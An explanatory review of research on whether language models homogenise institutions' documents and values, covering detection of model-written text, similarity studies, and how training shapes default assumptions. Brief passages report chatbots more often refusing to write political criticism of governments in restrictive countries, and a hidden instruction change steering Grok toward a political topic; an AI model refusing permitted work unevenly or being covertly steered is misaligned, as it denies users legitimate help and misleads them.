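# Do generative AI tools make institutions' documents and values more alike?

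## What is the question, and what would answer it?

Schools, courts, government agencies and firms now write some of their documents with language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most users rely on a handful of these models, so organisations with little else in common may get their first drafts from the same model. Researchers in psychology, law and computer science have begun to ask whether the documents will become more alike as a result, and whether the values behind them will too.

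Suppose education ministries in two countries each want a policy on appraising teachers. In one country, inspectors from the capital have always judged teachers, while in the other, head teachers do it informally and write little down. An official in each ministry types the same one-line request into the same AI assistant, and both get back a policy with yearly classroom observations, a four-level scoring rubric and individual targets. Neither official asked for targets. Either could delete them, but someone would first have to notice that including them was a choice, and people have little reason to look for choices in a draft that reads well. If both ministries adopt their drafts with light changes, two systems that used to differ will have the same policy on paper, which may or may not change how anyone in either country appraises teachers.

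The case is invented, but officials have done something close to it. The Alaska Beacon (2024) reported that Alaska's education commissioner used generative AI to draft a proposed policy on cellphones in schools. The draft did not disclose the use of AI and cited academic studies that do not exist, and some of the false material reached the state's Board of Education. According to Rest of World, South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, 17 days after publishing it, because it cited fake research that AI had produced. Invented citations exposed the use of AI in both documents, but a borrowed assumption about how to appraise teachers would be much harder to catch because it contains nothing false.

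### Where a default comes in

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes by making that prediction over and over. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the text comes mostly from the web and books. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. If given the opening lines of a policy, it continues in the manner of the policies it learned from. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example answers, have people rate its outputs, and adjust it towards the outputs those people preferred. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that prediction still drives most of the model's behaviour after post-training. If so, the appraisal policy will depend a good deal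 on which kinds of policy are most common in the training text, and to some extent on what the raters liked.

A one-line request for a teacher appraisal policy leaves nearly everything open, including who appraises teachers, how often, against what standard, and what happens to those who do badly. The model has to fill each gap with an assumption, called a default. Ministries encountered other people's defaults long before language models, whenever they hired a consultant or copied a neighbour's policy. The number of ministries that now go to the same few suppliers may be new.

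### What could become the same

Two documents can share a style, with the same vocabulary, headings and rhythm. They can share content, as when both require yearly observation. They can also share values. Both might assume, for example, that appraisal exists to raise measured performance rather than to help colleagues learn from one another. Documents that are alike in one of these ways may differ in the others. Two policies written in the same managerial prose may give power to different people, while policies in different languages may rest on the same idea of a good teacher. Style is the easiest of the three to count, so it is tempting to treat a finding about style as a finding about values.

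Homogenization, the usual word for the process, means a fall in the variety of a set of texts relative to a stated comparison set. The comparison matters because the ministries' two drafts might be very similar and still be no more similar than the policies that two teams of consultants would have written.

The values a document states can also differ from the ones people act on. A policy can declare that teachers own their professional development while head teachers go on scoring them for pay. "Institutional values" therefore has to cover the assumptions about what is good, owed or worth pursuing in both an organisation's documents and its practice. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey, makes a sharper distinction between an organisation, such as a school or a court, which has formal roles and resources, and an institution, which consists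 of the "commonly circulating norms and values" of a whole field such as education or medicine. In that sense, a ministry can replace its appraisal policy overnight without changing the institution, because the institution consists of what teachers and officials tacitly expect of one another. People also call the ministry itself an institution, which does no harm as long as the document and the expectations stay distinct.

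### The worry as its proponents state it

Sourati and colleagues, who work in computer science and psychology at the University of Southern California, draw on several disciplines to make the case about language and thought. They argue that groups reason well partly because their members differ in how they speak, what they believe and how they solve problems. Models learn from text that overrepresents dominant languages and outlooks, and training favours patterns that are frequent and generalise easily, and loses much of the rest. The researchers argue that outputs therefore drift towards the language and outlooks of English-speaking, well-off populations of the Global North. People who write with the models pick up their phrasing and framing, and the text they publish is then used to train later models.

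Schools and books also spread uniform ideas, but Sourati and colleagues argue that a reader has to absorb a book's way of reasoning and adapt it before using it, whereas a model supplies reasoning that is already done. They worry that models may affect much more than prose style and "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning". They grant that some standardization is useful, since variety makes coordination harder and a standard language can reduce bias against nonstandard dialects. A ministry with no appraisal policy might reasonably welcome a competent common one.

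Hartzog and Silbey reach a bleaker conclusion about a wider class of technology, including facial recognition and automated content moderation as well as language models. They think civic institutions last because the people in them argue, answer for their decisions and slowly revise the rules, and that AI systems weaken this process in several ways. Staff lose skills when they hand over the tasks that demand them. Automation removes the points at which somebody would have stopped to reflect or object, so the institution stops adapting. People who deal with machines also deal less with each other, and lose the shared purpose that makes honest disagreement possible. Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", and argue that the harm comes from using the systems as designed, whatever the companies intend.

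Convergence is not Hartzog and Silbey's main subject, but their argument fits with that of Sourati and colleagues. Inspectors, head teachers and the teachers' union might once have spent a year debating a new appraisal policy, during which everyone found out what they disagreed about. Sourati and colleagues give a reason to expect the same assumptions in many ministries' drafts, and Hartzog and Silbey give a reason to expect that nobody will debate them.

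### Five steps from a draft to a school

To get from two similar drafts to two similar school systems, all of the following would have to be true.

1. Models share defaults. If different models, or one model on different days, gave very different answers to the same open request, the two ministries' drafts would match only by luck. Researchers can check this by putting one request to many models many times and measuring how similar the answers are, preferably beside answers that people wrote.
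2. The defaults survive the context a user supplies. Few officials would really type one line. They would paste in the education act, the union agreement and the old policy. The useful experiment adds such material piece by piece and looks at whether the rubric and the targets disappear or merely acquire local names.
3. The defaults survive human editing. Here the evidence has to come from people at work: what they write alone, what they write when they start from a model's draft, and whether their position moved along with their wording.
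4. The defaults appear in adopted documents. This calls for archives of real policies, judgments and strategies from before and after November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also calls for some way of separating the models' effect from everything else that makes documents alike, such as a new law that all of them must cite.
5. Practice changes as a result. Somebody has to go into the schools and find out who observes whom, and what follows from a bad score. Language models are too recent to have left a long record of this kind. Countries have been adopting one another's education policies for much longer, and research on what happened next is the nearest substitute.

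Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. A laboratory finding that models repeat each other doesn't show what a ministry adopted. Earlier steps can also do some harm even if a later one doesn't happen. If policies converged while classrooms stayed as they were, the main loss would be information, because readers could no longer learn from the documents how two school systems differ.

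### How much institutional writing involves models

This question would matter little if few organisations wrote with large language models (LLMs). It is hard to tell whether a model wrote a particular document, but researchers can estimate the LLM share of a large collection, which is the fraction of its sentences that a model wrote or altered.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed the method on peer reviews for AI conferences. Models overuse certain words. In the 2024 reviews for one conference, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate". To turn such shifts into a share, Liang and colleagues collected reviews that people wrote before ChatGPT and had a model write reviews of the same kind. They used the frequency of each adjective in the two sets to estimate how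 probable any sentence is if a person wrote it (P) and if a model wrote it (Q). They then treated a new collection as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, and took the LLM share to be the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable.

As an invented example, suppose a word occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 30 of every 1,000 model sentences. If it occurs in about 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new batch, that rate could be explained by a model having written roughly 10% of the batch. The real estimate pools many words at once. It can't show whether a particular reviewer used a model, since people do write "meticulous", but a jump across thousands of reviews is hard to explain without model use. For the conferences that Liang and colleagues studied, the estimated shares ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%.

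Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, applied the method to organisations' writing. They counted text as LLM-assisted only if a model had generated or substantially changed it, beyond fixing spelling and grammar. On Newswire, a service that distributes corporate press releases, the share was 24.3% in December 2023 and 23.8% the following September. On the larger PRNewswire, it levelled off at about 16.5%. In LinkedIn job postings, the share was only 3–4% overall, but it was higher among firms that advertise few vacancies. By October 2023, it was 14.1% for such firms founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980. In press releases from United Nations country teams, the share rose from 3.1% in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1% two quarters later and 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024.

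The UN figures are slightly too high. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on UN releases from before ChatGPT, which contained no model text, it estimated a share of 2.5%. When they mixed in 10% model text, it estimated 13.1%. The true share behind the starting figure of 3.1% is therefore close to zero, and 13.7% probably corresponds to a true share of 10 or 11%. The method also misses model text that people have edited heavily, which lowers its estimates by an unknown amount, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading them as a lower bound.

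These numbers stop in September 2024, when the curves had flattened. Liang and colleagues could not tell whether use had levelled off or newer models had become harder to detect. Measurements from 2026 mostly show further growth, but they use different methods and cover different documents, so they cannot simply be added to the old curves.

- In the US Congress, the share of members' press releases containing an em-dash with no spaces around it, a common habit of models, rose from about 13% in 2021–2023 to 24.8% in 2025, as Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, found in 146,239 releases. Offices present throughout changed too, so new members are not the whole story. Czuma calls the result exploratory, because the data failed one of the study's own preregistered checks.
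- Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier, a program that labels texts one at a time. It flagged 2.1% of written statements to the UK Parliament in early 2026 and 6.5% of motions in the Swedish parliament's 2025–26 session. At least one paragraph was suspect in 15% of the British texts and 9% of the Swedish ones. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI.
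- Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a commercial detector over ten series of US and Chinese government-related documents. The flagged fraction was near zero in 2021. By 2026 it averaged 5% for the American series and 7% for the Chinese, with wide margins of error.

These averages combine policy documents with writing about policy, a distinction that matters for the ministries. The American series with the highest scores were an army journal and the news pages of a defence research agency. AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, showed no signal. In the United States, at least, people seem to have used models to write about policy before using them to write policy itself. China looks different. Its internet regulator had one of the highest scores among the Chinese series, 13%, but that series mixes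 binding rules with news and commentary.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language webpages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release, but on only about 1% of pages at .gov and .edu addresses. That low figure favours the sceptic, but it doesn't settle the question, because it counts old pages along with new ones and, for .gov in early 2026, amounts to about five pages out of 669. Signs of AI use are much more common in academic writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing how often 379 telltale words appeared in abstracts from 2022 and from 2025.

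Comparisons between countries or professions need more caution than trends within one of them. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) applied a single word-frequency benchmark to journal papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The estimates of AI use should have been close to zero, but they ranged from under 1% in mathematics to 17% in both economics and management and the group of fields that includes education. Benchmarks built separately for each country and field removed most of the variation. Scholars of management and education seem to have already written somewhat like the models, so some of the resemblance between a ministry's prose and a chatbot's may predate the use of chatbots.

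An LLM share also measures only how much text models helped produce. Twenty firms could draft every press release with a model and still publish quite different releases if each asked for something different or if the models rarely gave the same answer twice.

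## Do language models give the same answers?

If the officials in the two ministries used the same AI assistant, their drafts will be similar if the model gives similar answers each time it receives the same request (within-model repetition). If they used assistants from different companies, their drafts will be similar only if different models give similar answers (between-model similarity). This would be harder to avoid, because a ministry could not get a different draft by switching suppliers. Researchers have measured both, mostly with short creative requests, and disagree about how much the measurements prove.

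### Measuring sameness

To compare thousands of answers, researchers usually turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program computes from the text. The program has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows, u and v:

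cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. For a pool of answers, researchers average the score over all pairs. Some report distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a lower number means the answers are more alike.

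This method is quick and works on any text, but an average similarity of 0.8 could come from a pool of close paraphrases or from one popular idea plus a handful of different ones. Researchers can instead sort the answers by idea and count the ideas. A plain count gives an idea that appears once the same weight as one that appears 800 times, so researchers often use the effective number of ideas, exp(H), where H = −Σ p ln p is the Shannon entropy and p is the share of answers that contain each idea.

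Suppose 100 drafts of an appraisal policy contain four schemes. In 80 drafts, a senior colleague scores lessons against a rubric; in 10, teachers observe each other; in 5, they assess themselves; and in 5, the school uses pupils' test results. H is then 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.71, so the effective number of schemes is exp(0.71), or about 2.0. If the four schemes had been equally common, it would have been 4. Two equally common schemes would also give 2.0, so a study has to report the share of the most common scheme as well. The result also depends on which drafts are counted as having the same scheme, and two people might judge that differently.

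### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested more than 70 models on 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that made its choice of words partly random. For the 25 models that the paper covers in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

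Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The paper's main illustration used 1,250 answers from 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers by their embeddings and saw two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

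In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged both the illustration and the scores. They put nearly the same request about time to 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each, and did the same for 11 other topics. A language model then identified the comparisons in each of the 750 answers about time. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. There were also many rarer comparisons. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) The original data showed the same pattern. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics, so the example makes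 the problem look worse than it usually is.

The amount of variety depends on which answers are counted. Across all the comparisons in the 750 answers, the effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but much of that variety came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used the river and the effective number was 1.9. An official who asks for a policy usually gets one draft, so the lower figure is the closer analogy. If two people each took one of those 617 answers at random, both would get the river about 72% of the time.

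Schaeffer and colleagues question what the scores should be compared with. They point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a language and a tone, so they are bound to score higher than answers to unrelated requests. They looked instead at pairs of answers to the same request that contain different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program decided which ideas were different. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers make the same point.

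Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas.

Another measurement also shows that the models overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers from the pool of 1,250 and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if no two models ever overlapped, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it would be about 22 if the choice of model made no difference.

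The most serious gap is that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and they might do it as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers for answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jiang and colleagues showed that models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues got almost the same within-model similarity from their own models, 0.805 on average, and they accept that one metaphor dominates. The re-analysis showed that Jiang and colleagues' scores exaggerate how similar the ideas are, and that this data doesn't support the conclusion that models are less varied than people.

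### Comparisons with people

Other researchers do have human answers, though none has an ideal set. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers. In one test, both groups listed creative uses for a common object, such as a fork. Scored one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as people's. But the models' lists were more alike, with an average distance of 0.459 between two models' lists and 0.738 between two people's. A shared way of writing could explain some of this difference, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the comparison with one-word uses only. The gap narrowed but remained, with average distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a test that rewards unusual answers is poorly suited to predicting what an official gets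 from a routine request.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary use. They took 390 requests in 13 languages from a public collection in which about three volunteers had answered each request, and had each of 23 models answer every request 50 times. On average, answers from different models were less alike (similarity 0.750) than answers from the same model (0.857), but more alike than answers from different people (0.657).

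Answers from the same model were more alike than people's answers in all 13 languages, and answers from different models were more alike than people's in all but Basque. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, which could have inflated the similarity scores. Davey and colleagues checked this for the same-model comparison by cutting every answer to 500 characters, and the gap barely changed. The gap also appeared when they counted shared four-character strings instead of using embeddings.

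The gap tended to be wider in languages that a model handled better, as measured by a translation test. Davey and colleagues don't claim that being better at a language makes a model's answers more alike. If it does, answers in smaller languages may become more uniform as models improve.

The volunteers wrote their requests separately in each language, so the study compares answers to a Japanese request only with other answers to that request, not with answers to a Polish one. It shows that models' answers resemble one another within a language, but two ministries that work in different languages could still get different drafts. Ten of the 13 languages are European, and all 23 models are available for anyone to download, which leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

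Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the dispute about embeddings by asking for single words and checking whether they matched. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies. The 87 models from major developers gave slightly more uniform answers than the whole group, so obscure small models are not responsible for the result. The one-word rule doesn't explain it either, at least for trees, since oak still came first in 95% of the replies when Parikh dropped the rule.

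The alternatives were often the same too. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. If the same is true of institutional drafts, an official who rejects the first suggestion may get the same second suggestion as everyone else.

For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had done a similar task about two decades earlier. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. On the 14 categories with full human data, counting one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The tasks differed somewhat, because the students had listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first, but the gap is large and measuring it doesn't require a similarity threshold.

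Countries were an exception. Two-thirds of the students named the United States. The models named it only twice in 820 answers and more often named Japan, France and Canada. People from around the world would presumably have named many countries, mostly their own. Officials in different countries likewise draw on different backgrounds when they write for themselves, but a one-line request to a model doesn't include those differences.

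Agreement also varied widely by question. The top answer's share was 58% in the median category, but only 23% when models were asked for a virtue, where the top answer was honesty. Models therefore may not agree about appraisal as much as they do about trees.

### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing only models from different providers released at about the same time. On the creative-uses test, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Infinity-Chat requests, which are closer to what people really ask, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

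That small fall may be partly due to how similarity was measured. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated only moderately with embedding similarity (0.417) and somewhat better with a method that matches the answers sentence by sentence (0.606). Qiu and colleagues then applied 25 measures to 15 models from five developers, released between 2024 and 2026. Different models had moved 10% closer together when measured by embeddings, but almost 10% further apart when measured by sentence matching. Most of the other measures that changed, such as length and vocabulary, also showed growing differences between models, though models became more alike in when they used lists.

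By contrast, each model's own answers grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures where within-model repetition changed significantly. These were downloadable models of modest size, and larger commercial ones may have developed differently. On this evidence, two ministries using the same assistant have more reason to expect matching drafts than they had in 2024. Ministries using different assistants can expect the same general approach but perhaps not the same provisions, which matter a great deal in a policy.

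### From metaphors to policies

A request for an appraisal policy leaves dozens of choices open, while a request for a metaphor or a tree leaves only one. Suppose a policy involves ten choices, and 80% of drafts take the most common option on each. If the choices were independent, only about 11% of drafts would take the common option on all ten (0.8^10), yet any two drafts would agree on six or seven of the ten on average. Whole documents could therefore look varied while sharing most of their assumptions. Real choices are not independent, since a draft with a scoring rubric will probably include lesson observations too. Actual drafts might therefore match more often than this, but none of the studies above measured how often they do.

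Similarity scores are also a poor way to compare values, because developers train embedding programs mainly to match texts on the same topic. If two appraisal policies were identical except that one let a low rating reduce a teacher's pay and the other forbade it, their embeddings would probably be almost the same, although the policies would treat teachers very differently.

Asking models for judgements comes closer to testing their values. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models answered questions about emotional norms in different cultures on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings from different models correlated at 0.72 on average, while ratings from models and people correlated at 0.47. The models agreed with each other more than with the people whose norms they were rating. This is evidence of a shared outlook on one subject, but that subject is very different from running a school.

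To find out whether drafts share a value, someone has to read them and record what each one assumes, for example whether appraisal exists to help teachers improve or to decide their pay. The effective number can then be calculated for those assumptions, as it was for rivers and thieves, but it would still have to be compared with the number for a set of human drafts.

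## Where do a model's default assumptions come from?

Training data partly explains a model's defaults. On this account, both ministries' drafts contain individual targets for teachers because most appraisal policies on the web do. Models' output, though, varies less than it would if they simply reproduced their training data. If 60% of the policies in the training text had targets and a model kept that proportion, four in ten drafts would have none. Yet 95% of the trees that models named for Parikh were oaks, and oaks surely make up a smaller share of the trees people write about. Something between the training text and the finished draft must strengthen some assumptions and weaken others.

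### From web text to an answer

The pretraining text limits what a model can know. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) tested models on questions built from Wikipedia articles in several languages, and the models did better when the knowledge also existed in English. The paper acknowledges that subjects without an English article may be harder. Knowing about a practice also doesn't make it a model's default assumption. A model might accurately describe Finnish teacher appraisal when asked, yet never propose it to a ministry.

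The way a model picks its words can narrow its answers further. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and software draws one at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely words, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next word determines which of three appraisal schemes a draft uses, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, squaring and rescaling changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, almost every draft uses the first scheme, even though the model gave the other two a combined probability of 40%.

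Temperature explains only part of the sameness. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) repeatedly asked a post-trained model questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions. At a temperature of 0.3, the model gave much the same answer every time for 62% of the questions. At 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen, it still did so for 38%.

Post-training may also shape a model's default assumptions. Other models now often write the example answers used to train a new model, so it can pick up the habits of a few "teacher" models. Ratings, which may come from people or from models, can exaggerate a majority's taste. If 60% of raters like a draft with targets, training towards a single score can produce targets in far more than 60% of drafts, because the score doesn't record that the other raters disagreed.

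Some developers also train a model to follow a list of written principles, and many add standing instructions that users don't see. These rules can change a model's answers even when the web text it was trained on stays the same. For example, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind Grok had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic.

These causes are hard to distinguish using only a model's answers. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports on a study by the Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models, in English, for pamphlets, limericks and other political criticism. The models were much more willing to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile and Japan than in countries such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, where the law restricts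 such criticism. The Board could not say whether the models had learned this pattern from their training text or whether it came from companies weighing their legal risks. Researchers need copies of a model from before and after post-training to separate the two causes.

### Where the variety goes

Liu asked the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each question ten times and grouped the answers that shared enough word pairs. The base model gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question, and the post-trained version gave 3.58. The post-trained version gave only one distinct answer to 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model. Grouping by word pairs probably overstates the variety of the base model's answers, since two rambling answers that make the same point would count as different, but the gap is large.

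Liu blames the ratings rather than the example answers. The evidence comes mainly from a different model, Zephyr. Its share of questions with a single answer was 0% before post-training, 1.5% after the example answers and 4.0% after the ratings. These changes are small, and for a third model, Tulu 3, the share was only 0.5% at the end of post-training. The severity clearly depends on how a developer does the post-training, but the evidence that ratings in general are the cause is weaker.

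Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had better material for *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, because the developers of Olmo 3 published copies of the model from each stage of training, along three separate routes. The "Think" route trains the model to reason at length before it answers, using example answers from just two teacher models. The "Instruct" route trains it to answer directly, using a wider range of examples. The "RL-Zero" route skips both examples and ratings, and only rewards the model for answers that pass an automatic check. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

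| Route | Example answers | Ratings | Rewards for checked answers | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Training on example answers reduced variety the most on both full routes, and the loss was larger when the examples came from only two models. The Instruct route started from the Think model as it was after Think's first stage, and training on broader examples typically restored about 40% of the lost variety. The two routes still ended with nearly the same amount of variety.

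Some of the variety was lost because post-trained models make fewer mistakes than base models, which is an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a set of instructions with checkable formats. Story writing has no correct answers. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a model acting as judge preferred the post-trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. An official would probably prefer a policy written by the post-trained model for similar reasons, and might not notice the narrowing, since the Think model's stories used more varied wording as their content became more alike.

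Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training reveals a sameness already present in the base model. They gave three base models the start of a sentence to complete, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is ...", and got varied endings, including a rubber band and a worm. Then they put a typical assistant's opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", in front of it. With this opening, 87% of Llama 3.1's answers compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief. A few assistant-like words were enough to bring out these clichés without any post-training.

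Fortier and colleagues' second experiment tested whether example answers could replace the cliché. They trained the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. When they added one example of the comparison the model already used most for a topic, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of its answers. When they instead added an absurd example, in which time is a sandwich, the model did not use it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. They conclude that example answers can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because the model learned the sandwich comparison from five to seven copies of the example. Developers train on millions of examples, so an assumption that recurs in them could well become a default even if it was rare on the web.

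These findings mostly don't conflict. A base model imitates whichever kind of writer its opening words suggest. Its answers are varied after a bare opening, but after an opening in an assistant's voice, it behaves like the narrower group of writers who would plausibly sound that way. Post-training makes the assistant's voice permanent, so the finished model's answers vary much less than the base model's did after a bare opening, even where the preference for rivers came from pretraining.

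Liu thinks the example-answer stage preserves variety, while the other two papers find that answers are already narrow at this stage. Much of this disagreement comes from how they measured variety. Liu and Fortier both tested a version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Liu counted only questions on which every answer fell into one group, so a fall from eight ideas to two would not change the count. Fortier and colleagues used average embedding similarity, and most requests scored above 0.7 after this stage. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically score about 0.7 too, so that figure doesn't show that the ideas had become the same.

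The papers also suggest different remedies. Karouzos and colleagues think the choice of training data determines how much variety survives, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse example answers would solve the problem. The Olmo results partly support both views, because broader examples restored variety but later training stages removed most of it.

In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining text could not by itself predict which comparisons a model would converge on, so models may not simply copy the most frequent phrase on the web. The comparison a model favoured also sometimes changed between the base model and the finished assistant. It therefore makes sense to study what the defaults contain separately from at which stage of training they arise.

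### American facts

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country but don't name one, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" Their test, LocQA, has 2,156 items, made from 44 questions in 12 languages with answers for 49 countries and regions. A question in Korean would normally call for a Korean answer, while one in Spanish could call for any of 20 answers.

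Mor-Lan and colleagues measured the lean towards the United States by taking the share of responses in the 11 other languages that included the US answer and subtracting the share expected by coincidence. Such coincidences are common. Indonesia, for example, has the same drinking age as the US. The observed share was 50% and the expected share was 26%, so the average lean was 0.24. Individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

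Models more often added an American answer to the local one than replaced it. In 17.5% of responses, they gave the right local answer and added the American one unprompted. In another 8.7%, they gave an answer that was valid in the US but in only some of the countries that share the question's language, such as 911 as the emergency number for a question in Spanish. In 6.5%, they left out the local answer. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

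Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training strengthened the lean towards the United States in every model family they compared. They gave both versions three neutral examples first so that the base model would answer the question. The post-trained models listed more answers per question, and this increase had a 0.95 correlation with the increase in US answers. When their answers covered several countries, they kept including the United States. Larger models leaned further towards the United States both before and after post-training, which suggests that pretraining also contributes.

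That mechanism matters for the ministries because a policy has to settle on one arrangement and can't list five, so the LocQA result doesn't show that post-training would make an appraisal policy more American. But the lean was strongest on the kind of subject that policies deal with, at 0.23 to 0.30 for questions about language and about the state and country, compared with only 0.07 for leisure and culture.

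Among countries that share a language, models over-represented the larger ones. Spain and Mexico came up more often than their share of the answers would predict, and Honduras and Bolivia less often. If models mirrored the number of speakers, a country's representation should rise in proportion to its population. But a logarithmic curve explained 41% of the variation, compared with 14% for a straight line. On that curve, a tenfold larger population added only 0.19 to a score on which 1 means fair representation. This is only weak evidence against the theory that models mirror the amount of text each country produces, because population is a crude proxy for that amount.

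### Political answers

A model could learn emergency numbers from an American source without picking up American opinions. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*) provides the best evidence that training text also shifts judgements. The study began with articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or circulated through an official app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of a widely used open training set, shared long passages with these articles. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the matching text in place.

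Finding text in a training set doesn't prove that it affects a model's answers, so Waight and colleagues ran an experiment. They continued pretraining Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, with scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. They gave each version the same standard post-training in English. After just 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest.

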